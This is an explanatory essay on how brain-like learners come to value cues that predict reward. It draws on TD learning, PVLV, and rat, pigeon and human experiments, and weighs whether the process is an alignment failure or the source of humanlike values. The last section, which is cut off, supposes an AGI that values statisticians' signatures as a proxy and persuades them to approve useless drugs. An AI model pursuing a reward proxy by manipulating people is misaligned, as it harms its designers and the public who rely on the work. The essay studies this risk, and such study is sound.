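# Valuing What Predicts Reward: Alignment Failure or Source of Humanlike Values in Brain-Like AGI

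## How a brain-like learner comes to value what predicts reward

Cue-value transfer is the learning process by which something that predicts reward comes to have value of its own. In the textbook case, Ivan Pavlov's dogs began to salivate at a bell that regularly came before food. Animals will also work to obtain a cue because of its past pairing with reward, and psychologists call such a cue a conditioned reinforcer. For example, a rat will press a lever that does nothing except switch on a light, provided the light has often come just before food.

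The rat may then value the light only as a sign of food, or it may have come to value the light for its own sake and pursue it even when it no longer leads to food. The same uncertainty arises for any machine that learns in a similar way. This matters to AI safety because some researchers think it is worth preparing for an AI that learns and plans much as a brain does.

### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of things people do with their intelligence. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, describes one possible kind, brain-like AGI, as a machine that would use principles similar to those of the human brain. He describes the brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that AI researchers have yet to invent. A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error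 from a numerical reward, and a model-based one also builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. Byrnes's version is also "actor-critic", which means that one part, the actor, proposes actions (in a brain, also thoughts and plans) and another part, the critic, estimates how well they will turn out.

No brain-like AGI exists, and today's large language models are a different kind of system. Byrnes argues that they owe most of their abilities to imitating human text. An essay on his theory in the magazine *Asterisk* adds that their store of knowledge stays fixed once training ends, whereas a brain keeps learning. The essay also acknowledges that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, the theory has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years but allows that it could take more or less time, so the forecast is too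 loose to rely on heavily.

In this picture, the brain has two parts. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hardwired and supplies many innate drives, such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good", along with some social instincts. In an AGI, programmers would have to write the steering subsystem. Its source code would include a reward function, a rule that turns what is happening into a number, and each innate drive would be one part of that rule.

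Hardwired drives alone don't easily explain the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, an example from *Asterisk*, because the brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains hundreds or thousands of small predictors, called Thought Assessors. Each learns to forecast one signal of the steering subsystem from whatever the cortex is currently representing, and one of them forecasts how good or bad a thought is overall. Through these predictors, a learned concept can trigger an innate reaction.

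The essay calls the theory far from validated in its details, but cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is roughly what one would expect if evolution had put its specific instructions in those regions. Byrnes also acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists would reject the idea of a cortex that learns from scratch. Cue-value transfer requires only that some part of the system learns to forecast reward, which is a much weaker claim with considerably better evidence.

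### Reward, value and credit

Reward is the signal that the innate drives produce at a given moment, such as when food enters a hungry animal's mouth. Value is the learned estimate of how much reward a situation, thought or plan will lead to. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write the reward function, but the system would learn its values from experience. Its choices would depend heavily on those values, because a planner has to compare plans before any of them has produced a reward.

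Every value still traces back to reward. Byrnes illustrates this with MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learns by model-based reinforcement learning. If its reward is always zero, it will make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

Credit assignment is the process that determines which concept or action gains value when reward arrives. Byrnes gives the example of a first bite of an unfamiliar cake. The brain predicted a mildly pleasant taste, but the cake was far better, and the correction raised the value of the concept active at the time, eating this cake. Afterwards, a plan to order the cake looks good too. But the plate, the café and the company were also present at that first bite, and the credit won't necessarily go where an observer would put it.

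A cue can precede reward every time and still gain little value, an effect psychologists call blocking. In blocking experiments, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone together with a light, and food follows as before. When the experimenter tests the light alone, it has gained little value. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues, in *PVLV* (2007), reproduce the effect in a simulation and give the usual explanation that the tone already predicted the food, so the food was not surprising, and there is little to learn from an unsurprising outcome.

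### A worked example

The most widely used account of how value moves from a reward to its cue is temporal-difference learning. It makes surprise the quantity that drives all learning. Surprise here is a plain number, the difference between how things turned out and how the learner's estimate had them turning out:

surprise = reward now + value of the new situation − value of the previous situation

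new value of the previous situation = its old value + learning rate × surprise

In symbols, δ = r + γV(new) − V(previous), and V(previous) then rises by αδ, where α is the learning rate. The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant reward count for less. The arithmetic below uses γ = 1 for simplicity.

Suppose a tone precedes food worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The tone starts with a value of 0, so when the food arrives, the surprise is 1 and the tone's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone already predicts half of the food's value, so the surprise is 0.5 and the tone's value rises to 0.75. On the third, it rises to 0.875. After these three trials, a light begins to come on before the tone, and after three more, the food stops.

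| Trial | What happens | Surprise when food is due | Tone's value afterwards | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tone, food | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | tone, food | 0.5 | 0.75 | – |
| 3 | tone, food | 0.25 | 0.875 | – |
| 4 | light, tone, food | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.438 |
| 5 | light, tone, food | 0.063 | 0.969 | 0.688 |
| 6 | light, tone, food | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.828 |
| 7 | light, tone, no food | −0.984 | 0.492 | 0.906 |
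| 8 | light, tone, no food | −0.492 | 0.246 | 0.699 |
| 9 | light, tone, no food | −0.246 | 0.123 | 0.473 |

As the surprise at the food shrinks, a new surprise grows at the tone. The learner can't predict when the tone will come, so its arrival raises the expected value from 0 to 0.5, and later in training from 0 to 0.75. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine behave much like this. Early in training they fire in a burst when the reward comes, but later they fire at the cue instead, and their activity dips if the reward fails to arrive. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) notes that the match with the algorithm is quantitative and that experiments manipulating dopamine confirm its causal role in this kind of learning. The paper argues that dopamine also drives the animal's response directly, so it is probably not purely a teaching signal.

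Value also spreads to the light, which comes before the tone. When the tone sounds on trial 4, no food has arrived, so the reward at that moment is zero. But the tone raises the predicted reward by 0.875, and half of that increase is added to the light's value. The tone's value now has the effect that reward had on trial 1. It can also strengthen actions. If pressing a lever produced the tone, the surprise at the tone would strengthen the pressing, which is how the algorithm accounts for conditioned reinforcers. O'Reilly and colleagues give the everyday example of seeing cookies in a jar. The burst of dopamine at the sight, before any eating, can reinforce walking over and opening the lid.

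When the food stops, the tone's value halves on every trial. The light's value falls later. It even rises on trial 7, the first without food, because the learner updates it from the tone's value, which has not yet dropped when the tone sounds. After ten trials without food, the tone's value is about 0.001 and the light's is about 0.01. In this simple model, the tone never becomes an end in itself. Its value is a forecast of food, which the learner corrects when food repeatedly fails to arrive. A learner may keep seeking the tone for a while after the food stops, but only because the correction takes time.

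That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the tone's value falls only when the tone sounds and no food follows, so a learner that stops encountering the tone, or avoids situations that would test it, keeps the old value indefinitely. Second, according to *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain* (2019), temporal-difference learning gives a cue a single quantity and does not learn where the reward will appear or what sequence of events leads to it. The value 0.984 does not record that it came from food, or that food is worth having only when the learner is hungry. There is evidence that some human learning about cues has a similar limitation. *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* (2023) reports one kind of learning that adjusts when the outcome loses value and another that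 does not.

### PVLV: one system for rewards, another for cues

Temporal-difference learning passes value back one step at a time from a reward to earlier cues, and O'Reilly and colleagues object that one unreliable step weakens the whole chain. Outside the laboratory, what happens between cue and reward is rarely the same twice. A dog learns that a jingling leash means a walk, although the owner may first go to the bathroom, turn off the television and check e-mail. In one set of simulations, up to twelve distracting events came between cue and reward, and the reward came as rarely as one time in ten. The group's own model still learned to respond to the cue, while a temporal-difference learner became unreliable. The comparison somewhat favored the group's model, because it used the simplest version of the temporal-difference algorithm, which lacks the fading memory trace that helps more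 elaborate versions learn across gaps. O'Reilly and colleagues concede that some version might cope with these conditions.

*Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning* (2010) describes PVLV ("primary value, learned value"), a model in which two systems govern how dopamine neurons respond to rewards and cues. The primary-value system governs the response to a reward. It learns when to expect reward and cancels the burst that an expected reward would otherwise cause. The learned-value system governs the response to a cue, attaching value to cues and driving the burst when one appears.

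Cue-value transfer depends mainly on when the learned-value system can learn. In the 2007 model, it updates a cue's value only when a primary reward is present or the primary-value system predicts one. The strength of the cue's connection then changes by ε(r − LV)x, where ε is the learning rate, r the reward, LV the current learned value and x the activity of the cue. For the tone and the food, this gives the same figures as before, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

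The restriction does two jobs. Suppose the tone sounds for ten moments and the food arrives in the last of them. For nine moments the tone is on and there is no food. A rule of this form that learned all the time would count each of those moments as evidence against the tone, and with a slow learning rate the tone's value would settle near one tenth. With the restriction, the wait costs it nothing. The other job is to prevent a runaway loop. If the burst of dopamine at the tone could raise the tone's own value, a higher value would cause a larger burst, which would raise the value again, until the connection reached its maximum and extinction became practically impossible. In PVLV the reward itself trains the cue's value, so actual rewards keep the last word over every learned association. (Byrnes's model has a comparable arrangement, in which the innate circuits can either accept the learned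 estimate or override it.)

Under this rule, a cue can keep some of its value after the reward stops, a loophole that O'Reilly and colleagues mention only briefly. When food stops coming, the tone's value can fall only while the primary-value system still expects food, and that expectation is falling too. Whether the tone keeps its value can therefore depend on which of the two learning rates is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that the tone's value and the expectation both start at 1, and that updating stops once the expectation drops below 0.2. If the expectation falls by half on each trial and the tone's value by a fifth, then after three trials the expectation is 0.125, updating stops, and the tone keeps a value of 0.512, however often it sounds without food after that. If the rates are swapped, updating continues for eight trials and the tone's value falls to about 0.004. O'Reilly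 and colleagues give the learned-value system the faster rate so that extinction works as it should.

Timing is a weakness here because the rule depends on expecting food at the right moment. *Timing and expectation of reward* (2014), which develops a rival model, objects that PVLV relies on a ramping time signal, supposedly from the cerebellum, without explaining how that signal could adapt to different delays.

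PVLV and temporal-difference learning differ mainly in how they treat the light. In the 2007 model, a light can gain learned value only if it is still on when the food arrives, or if working memory keeps it active until then. The tone's value cannot pass directly to the light, so other parts of the brain have to link the light to the tone or to the animal's response. This fits the published evidence that cues two steps removed from reward can influence behaviour. O'Reilly and colleagues could find no report of the effect at three steps, where temporal-difference learning would predict no special difficulty. They also cite a 1972 experiment by Rizley and Rescorla that bears on whether things can come to be valued as ends in themselves. After an animal had learned to respond to a light because it preceded a tone, extinguishing the response to the tone usually left the response to the light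 intact. This may be only weak evidence that the response had become independent of its original basis, because the plain temporal-difference model also leaves the light's value unchanged until the light appears again.

In *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020) keep the learned-value and primary-value systems but relax the 2007 model's ban on learning between rewards. They point to evidence that a cue must come at least 50 to 100 milliseconds before an event for an animal to connect the two. Given that delay, the dopamine burst a cue causes arrives too soon to strengthen the same cue, so the model can avoid the runaway loop without the ban. Dopamine can then help train the values of cues, including cues that precede other cues. The strict ban is therefore specific to the 2007 version of PVLV. They also link the learned-value system to animals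 that approach the cue itself, and the primary-value system to animals that go to where the food will arrive.

The larger change is in what happens when the food stops. In the worked example, the tone gradually loses its value. Mollick and colleagues argue that animals instead learn something additional, that the tone brings no food here, which suppresses the old association without erasing it. If an animal learns to respond to the tone in one room and stops responding in a second, the response returns as soon as the animal is back in the first room. It often returns in an unfamiliar third room too. Relearning an extinguished association is also usually, but not always, faster than learning it the first time. In the model, separate groups of neurons represent the evidence for and against the coming reward, and only the evidence against depends on the surroundings.

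In a learner built this way, a value that seems to have disappeared could return in a new setting. Its return does not show that the animal wants the tone for its own sake, since the animal may reasonably expect food again in a new room. But it contradicts the plain model's prediction that experience without reward will erase a cue's value.

### Two views of the same process

Some researchers think cue-value transfer could give brain-like AGI the wrong goals. Designers would write a reward function with some purpose in mind, and the system would come to value whatever predicted reward during training. This might include a proxy goal, something that accompanied the intended goal in training and that the system pursues instead. A capable planner could then find ways to get the proxy without the thing its designers cared about. On this view, the transfer is a failure of alignment, the task of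 making an AI pursue what its designers intend, and it adds to the open problem of choosing a reward function. Byrnes warns that the wrong code in the reward slot would produce an AGI callously indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows what the right code is.

Others point out that people learn this way and end up caring about things other than food and comfort. Genes cannot specify an attachment to a particular friend or branch of mathematics. On this view, such attachments form when simple innate rewards give value to the people and activities that accompany them. The attachments then guide a person's choices in their own right, often against the original rewards. Shard theory is one version of this idea, and holds that reward builds up many context-dependent values in this way. If this idea is correct, humanlike values such as friendship and curiosity come about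 through the transfer of value from rewards to their predictors, and the designers of a brain-like AGI would have reason to use that process.

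## When a valued cue has become an end in itself

Byrnes describes how one of his own preferences changed. When he first had a smartphone, he would take it out of his pocket only to check Twitter. After a while, credit assignment made reaching for the phone appealing in itself, and he began pulling it out without knowing why.

Philosophers call a preference instrumental if someone wants a thing as a means to something else, and final if they want it as an end in itself. Byrnes doubts that the brain's algorithms distinguish fundamentally between the two. He thinks that when the steering subsystem endorses a thought, the computation looks the same whether the thought is good in itself or good for what it leads to. He mentions a survey by Spencer Greenberg in which some participants described the existence of beautiful things as a final goal, even if those things lay deep underground where no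 conscious being would see them. Byrnes finds it most interesting that some people would have to stop and think before agreeing or disagreeing. If their brains stored final goals separately, they could presumably look up the answer without deliberating.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks which of the many things called human values an AI should learn. One candidate is the human reward function, by which he means a person's innate disposition to treat things as valuable for the purpose of learning. Butlin says this function describes a person's "most fundamental values", because the person learns all their other values from it, and those others depend on circumstances. Food, sex and some social interactions are rewards in this sense, while people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friendships.

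The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Butlin's claim is about where values come from and Byrnes's is about how the brain handles them once they exist. Someone who learned to love chess only because a parent praised them for playing might keep playing if the praise stopped. Butlin also has doubts about treating the innate reward function as fundamental. People seem to learn values through several systems, which may use different reward functions, so there may be no single fundamental one. He adds that learned values influence later learning too, so the innate function is not the only thing that shapes what a person learns.

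To find out whether a cue has become an end in itself, one has to separate it from the reward and watch what the agent does. There are four ways to do this:

- The withdrawal test: the reward stops coming. Does the agent still pursue the cue?
- The devaluation test: the reward is still available but has lost its worth, for instance because it now makes the animal ill. Does the agent still pursue the cue?
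- The cost test: pursuing the cue means losing some of the reward. Does the agent pursue it anyway?
- The endorsement test: the agent understands how it came to want the cue and thinks the matter over. Does it still approve of the pursuit?

A habit, which is a fixed response to a situation, can appear to pass the first three tests. Byrnes's reaching for his phone may be only a habit. Someone who wants a thing as an end will also learn new ways of getting it, so if an animal learns a new action to get a cue, that is stronger evidence that it values the cue as an end than if it keeps repeating an old one.

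### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Much of the animal evidence comes from one procedure. A lever slides into a rat's cage and withdraws after eight or ten seconds, and then food arrives in a cup nearby, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the cup while the lever is out. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, grab or bite it. They treat it rather as if it were the food, typically biting a lever that precedes solid food and licking one that precedes a drink.

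Sign-tracking and goal-tracking rats both learn that the lever predicts food. Robinson and Flagel (2008), in *Dissociating the Predictive and Incentive Motivational Properties of Reward-Related Cues*, used the difference between them to separate a cue's power to predict from its power to attract. The lever became an effective conditioned reinforcer for sign-trackers, which would work to make it appear even when no food followed, but not for goal-trackers. This is some of the better evidence that a cue can become something an animal wants, because the sign-trackers did more than repeat the response they had made in training.

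The two types are ends of a range, and the mix varies with the strain of rat and even the supplier. Of the 47 rats in *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus Can Influence the Degree to Which* (2014), 29 were sign-trackers, 7 were goal-trackers and 11 were in between. The response also depends on the cue. A rat can approach and bite a lever, but a tone gives it nothing to approach and attracts it much less, even when the tone predicts food just as well.

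In sign-trackers, the dopamine burst moves from the food to the lever over training, much as in the worked example. In goal-trackers it stays with the food, although they too have learned that the lever predicts it. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) takes this as a problem for the idea that dopamine only carries the surprise signal of temporal-difference learning, since both groups should then show the same shift. Flagel and colleagues found in 2011 that rats needed dopamine to learn sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. This contrast now looks too sharp, because *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) found that rats needed D1-class dopamine receptors to learn either response, and needed D2-class receptors only for sign-tracking.

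People seem to differ in a similar way. Schad, Smolka and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes and pupils of 129 men and scanned their brains while the men learned which cues predicted reward. Those who behaved like sign-trackers showed a brain signal that matched the surprise term, while the goal-trackers appeared to rely on a model of which events follow which. Looking at a cue is weaker evidence of wanting it than biting it, and the study included only men. But if people do differ in this way, a learner can know that a cue predicts reward without the cue becoming attractive, so cue-value transfer involves more than learning to predict.

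### When the reward stops

The plain temporal-difference model predicts that a cue's value will decay once the food stops. *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics* (Townsend and Smith, 2025) describes in unusual detail how rats actually respond. Townsend and Smith trained 40 rats for twelve sessions. In each session, a lever appeared 25 times, each time followed by a food pellet. They then stopped the food for 20 of the rats, filmed them, and scored the video second by second. Most previous experiments had relied on automatic counts of lever presses, which miss an animal that sniffs the lever or stares at it.

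After five sessions without food, in which the lever appeared 125 times, the rats had almost entirely lost interest in it. They groomed or faced away while it was out, though they still pressed it a few times.

Beckmann and Chow (2015), in *Isolating the incentive salience of reward-associated stimuli*, and several other groups have found that sign-tracking fades more slowly than goal-tracking. This doesn't show that sign-tracking is independent of the reward, since a forecast of reward that is corrected slowly would also fade slowly. Sign-trackers' willingness to work for the lever doesn't show it either, because the tests are short, and a rat that works for the lever this week may not do so after a month in which it brings no food.

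Some trace of the cue may survive in the brain after the animal's behaviour has begun to change. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects*, Duffer, Gillis and Morrison (2023) recorded single neurons in the nucleus accumbens, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. During one session without food, the neurons that the lever excited responded less and less, while those it inhibited kept responding as before. Nobody knows whether the inhibited neurons carry anything like value, and they may only register that a familiar cue has appeared.

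The most relevant evidence in people comes from evaluative conditioning, in which an experimenter repeatedly shows something neutral, such as an unfamiliar face or brand, together with something people already like or dislike, and then measures how they feel about the neutral item. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues combined 214 such studies in a 2010 meta-analysis, *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans*, and found that the pairing shifted liking by about half a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker, but still present, when experimenters had afterwards shown the neutral item alone many times. It was considerably stronger in people who had noticed which things were paired.

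So acquired liking does better on the withdrawal test than a rat's attraction to a lever. But liking is less demanding than attraction, since a person can feel slightly warmer towards a brand for years without making any effort to buy it. Few of these experiments measured what people would do to get the item they had come to like.

### When the reward loses its worth

Withdrawing the reward gives the animal new evidence about the cue, whereas devaluation changes only the value of the reward. For example, an experimenter trains a rat to associate a lever with sugar, then makes the rat ill after it eats sugar elsewhere. The experimenter then presents the lever again without sugar, so the rat has no new pairings of the two to learn from. If the rat now ignores the lever, it must have been treating the lever as a sign of sugar and have taken the sugar's new value into account. If it keeps biting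 the lever, the lever seems to have value of its own.

Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, did this with 48 rats. Half drank sugar water in their home cages and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other half received the drink and the injection on different days. Afterwards, the first group drank far less sugar water, and many drank none. Yet when the lever returned, sign-trackers from this group approached it as much as before. Goal-trackers visited the cup less, and the drop was larger in those that had preferred the cup more strongly. Some of them switched to the lever.

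Other experiments support this. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015), the experimenters devalued food that a light had predicted, before the rats ever saw the lever. The rats that later became sign-trackers were the ones that kept responding to the light, although they had learned to avoid the food as well as the others had. This suggests a trait that the animal has before it becomes attached to any particular lever.

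Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*. They attribute the conflict to where earlier experimenters had made the rats ill. They fed rats pellets and then made them ill with lithium chloride, first in transport boxes and later in the chamber with the lever. The rats began eating more pellets again when the sessions moved to the chamber, which suggests that the aversion they learned in the boxes had not fully transferred. Once they had learned to avoid pellets in the chamber too, they approached the lever much less than control rats did. Making rats ill in the chamber without pellets did not have this effect, so the rats had not simply come to dislike the chamber.

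Morrison and colleagues measured their rats' aversion to sugar only in the home cage, so this criticism applies to their result. Later work from Morrison's own laboratory supports the criticism. Duffer and colleagues gave rats pellets in the test chamber and then made them ill, repeating this until the rats would eat none, generally after four or five rounds. Both sign-tracking and goal-tracking then fell sharply.

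Place can't be the whole explanation, though, because goal-trackers had also become ill in their home cages and still changed their behaviour in the test chamber. Enough of what they had learned must have carried over for them to use it, and sign-trackers used it less. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, devalued the pellets by letting rats eat as many as they wanted just before the test. After five training sessions, sign-trackers went to the lever as much as if they had filled up on ordinary chow, but after 17 sessions they went to it less. When the experimenters instead used illness in the home cage, again after 17 sessions, sign-trackers did not hold back, although the other rats did.

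Keefer and colleagues favour the explanation that a full rat needs no inference, because it is already full when the lever appears, while a rat that became ill elsewhere days ago has to put two memories together. On this account, sign-trackers are bad at that inference, so their persistence is poor evidence that they want the lever for its own sake. A rat that has failed to connect last week's nausea with today's lever may still value the lever entirely as a sign of food, but based on what the food was worth before the illness. More training also made sign-trackers more responsive to the worth of the food, at least when the change was in their own hunger. This is awkward for the phone example, where repetition is supposed to turn a means into an end.

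An experiment with salt provides striking evidence that a cue's value can depend on the present worth of its reward. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge trained rats with a lever that appeared before a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth. The rats hated the water and learned to turn away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to put the rats in a state of salt deficiency, which laboratory rats almost never experience. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it. They had not tasted the salt in their new state, so they could not have learned from experience that it was now good.

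A stored number can't explain this, because a lever worth −1 after training should have stayed at −1 until the rat tasted the salt again. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (2012) suggests that bodily need multiplies the value a cue has acquired. That works well for hunger, since a food cue worth 1 to a full rat might be worth 3 to a hungry one. But multiplying −1 by a positive number can't make it positive, and the salt lever went from bad to good. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which models earlier experiments with salt cues, therefore lets the animal's present state change the cue's value when the cue appears.

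Byrnes's picture of the brain naturally gives the same result. If one Thought Assessor learns to forecast a salty taste when the lever appears, and the steering subsystem sets the value of that taste, the forecast can stay the same while the value changes with the body's need for salt. Byrnes gives the example of nausea, which makes even a plan to eat cake unappealing. The cue's value in such a system depends entirely on the innate drives. Yet the rats still sniffed and nibbled a piece of metal, just as sign-trackers do when they look insensitive to devaluation, so the same behaviour can evidently have more than one basis.

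The human results are mixed too. Keefer and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by De Tommaso and colleagues in which people's sign-tracking continued after they had eaten their fill. Acquired liking, however, seems to change when people's liking for its source changes. Baeyens, Eelen and colleagues reported in 1992 that after people came to think worse of a face they had liked, they also lost some of their liking for the neutral face that had appeared with it.

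### When the cue costs reward

In the best-known stories about animals and cues, the animal loses food. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes how the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland taught a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. When it had one coin, the raccoon rubbed it against the inside of the box, pulled it out and held it for several seconds before letting go. When the Brelands required two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time although it brought no food, and the Brelands had to abandon a planned display with a piggy bank.

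The Brelands attributed the raccoon's behavior to instinct. Raccoons rub and dip their food, and the coins had become enough like food to trigger the same movements. On this explanation, the coins still gained something from being paired with food, but that may have been only the power to set off a feeding routine, without the coins becoming a goal.

Williams and Williams set up a clearer conflict in 1969. A disc lit up for a few seconds before grain arrived, and pigeons began to peck at it. The experimenters then arranged that any peck would turn off the light and cancel the grain. A bird could eat every time by not pecking, yet the pigeons kept pecking and losing food. Amaya and colleagues cite a related experiment from 1974 by Hearst and Jenkins, who put the light at one end of a chamber and the food at the other. Pigeons pecked at the light even though this kept them from reaching the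 food.

This looks like strong evidence for an end in itself, but a learner that values the light purely as a forecast of food can do exactly the same. Suppose the grain is worth 1 and the bird pecks on a share *p* of trials. Grain then follows the light on the remaining trials, so the light's learned value V settles at

V = 1 − p

Suppose also that the value of the light directly drives pecking, whatever pecking leads to. In the simplest case, the chance of a peck equals the light's value, so p = V. Then V = 1 − V, which gives V = 0.5. The bird pecks half the time and loses half its food, indefinitely. If it happens to peck on only 30% of trials, grain follows on the other 70%, the light's value rises towards 0.7, and pecking increases again. If it pecks on 80%, the value falls towards 0.2 and pecking declines. The bird therefore passes the cost test, because it keeps pecking even though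 it loses food by doing so. But it fails the withdrawal test, because if the experimenter withdraws the grain altogether, V goes to zero and the pecking stops.

This learner fails because its approach behaviour doesn't depend on the consequences. Real rats do somewhat better. Townsend and Smith put their other 20 rats on a schedule like the pigeons', in which pressing the lever cancelled that trial's pellet. Presses fell over five sessions, at about the same rate as in the rats that got no food. Judging by an automatic count of presses, both groups would have seemed to be losing interest. But video showed that most of the rats that could still earn food spent at least 80% of the time on the lever, though they had largely replaced biting and grabbing with sniffing, staring and light touches. They had learned to avoid the behaviour that lost them food and had kept much of the rest. The lever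 still predicted a pellet whenever they didn't press it, so a prediction of food would produce this continued interest.

In some experiments, sign-trackers are more likely than goal-trackers to cross an electrified floor to seek cocaine when a cue for the drug is present. This shows that the cue is a powerful motivator, but not whether the animals want the cue itself or the cocaine it stands for.

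Cues can also work against people's interests, though the harm is smaller. Heck (2026) reviews experiments in which a cue for an uncertain reward draws people's attention more strongly than a reliable one, even when looking at it makes them worse at the task. Animals, too, pursue a cue more persistently when the reward comes unpredictably. This is hard to explain if a cue's value is just a forecast of reward, because a cue that brings food half the time should then be worth half as much as one that always does. Heck attributes the effect to an evolved tendency to explore when things are unpredictable. If that's right, some of a cue's pull comes from the uncertainty around it rather than the reward. A phone that only sometimes has something interesting on it is one such cue.

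### What a person would endorse

Rats can't take the endorsement test, and it measures something different from the other three. Byrnes keeps reaching for his phone without knowing why, so there is little for him to endorse. Many people would happily get rid of the same habit. Approval doesn't guarantee persistence either, since a person may firmly approve of learning the piano but seldom feel like practising.

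Butlin discusses the Experience Machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank. If pleasure is the reward, a life in the machine would score very highly on a human reward function, yet many philosophers judge that it would not be a good life. Someone who came to value a friend because the friend's company was rewarding might refuse to exchange the friend for a simulation that felt the same. They would be turning down the reward to keep the thing that used to predict it, which is roughly what it means to value the friend as an end.

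The person has never been in the machine, so they judge it by how the thought of it strikes them now, which depends on the values they have already learned. Byrnes makes a similar point about cocaine. He knows that it would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved, because credit assignment responds strongly to first-hand experience and hardly at all to reading. A refusal may therefore express either a final preference or a forecast that trying the machine would have overturned, and the two look alike from the outside.

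People's answers can also be less settled than they sound. If Byrnes is right that many would have to stop and think about hidden beauty underground, then the endorsement test partly measures preferences that people form when asked, rather than final preferences they already had. Their answers can still be useful, because people do act on conclusions they have just reached.

### Money

Money is the obvious human candidate for a cue that became an end. Nobody is born wanting banknotes, but for most people they have preceded food, comfort and company thousands of times. In *Money as Tool, Money as Drug* (2006), Lea and Webley compared two theories of why people want money so much. The tool theory holds that people want money for what it buys. The drug theory holds that money, like a drug, triggers motives that evolved for other purposes without providing the benefits they evolved to secure.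 Lea and Webley concluded that the tool theory is incomplete, since it doesn't easily explain why people cling to familiar coins and notes when new ones are worth the same, or why money makes an awkward gift. They suggested that money exploits human instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

According to the drug theory, money has a pull of its own that comes from instincts about exchange and objects. People sometimes mistake this for cue-value transfer, in which the pull would come from money's history of being paired with food and comfort. The raccoon's behavior could likewise be explained by either instinct or acquired value.

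People who see money as only a tool can also explain the miser, who is usually the first example of someone who wants it for itself. A hoard buys security and standing even if its owner never spends it. The withdrawal test would settle the matter, but money hardly ever stops being useful. Hyperinflation comes closest, and people then behave as the tool theory predicts. In Germany in 1923, workers hurried to spend their wages before prices rose again instead of collecting marks for the pleasure of having them. They still wanted something that could buy things, and that remained useful throughout. The evidence that people value money as an end in itself therefore comes from oddities in how they treat it, which are real but fairly small compared with how quickly they abandon a currency that buys nothing.

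### Which cue values pass

| What the agent values | Reward stops | Reward loses its worth | Cue costs reward | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, for a goal-tracker | Fades | Interest falls | Little evidence | Not applicable |
| Lever, for a sign-tracker | Fades, usually more slowly | Falls if the rat learns of the change in the same place; often persists otherwise | Persists, in a form that costs less | Not applicable |
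| Face or brand liked through pairing | Weakens, but some liking remains | Liking changes too | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Reaching for a phone | Hard to test, because the phone still pays off at times | Little evidence | Persists at a small cost in time and attention | Often not |
| A particular currency | People drop it | People drop it | Disputed | Mostly as a means |

None of these examples passes every test. When people come to like something because it was paired with a reward, that liking comes closest to outlasting the reward, but it is mild and seems to change when the reward does. Sign-trackers are attracted far more strongly to the lever, but they lose that attraction once food has been absent for long enough. The best candidates for real ends are things like a friend whom someone would not exchange for a simulation, but these cases have been studied in the fewest experiments.

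The pigeon may be a more important example for brain-like AGI than the miser. It lost food because the light's value drove its behaviour directly and the light predicted food just often enough to maintain that value. This didn't require the pigeon to value the light for its own sake. A system could likewise sacrifice what its designers wanted, for as long as training kept rewarding it, without acquiring a final goal of its own.

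## The argument that valuing the cue is an alignment failure

Unlike a pigeon that loses its own grain by continuing to peck at a light, an AI that pursues a cue instead of what the cue used to predict harms the people who built it.

Suppose a company builds a brain-like AGI to find new medicines, and writes a reward function that pays out whenever a clinical trial shows that a drug works. The company's statisticians sign off every successful trial shortly before the reward arrives, and the AGI comes to value their signature. The argument that this is an alignment failure has four premises:

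1. The designers want one thing, in this case medicines that work.
2. The learner comes to value something that predicted it, in this case the signature.
3. In new conditions the two come apart. The AGI might become persuasive enough to get a signature for a useless drug.
4. A capable agent then pursues the cue at the designers' expense.

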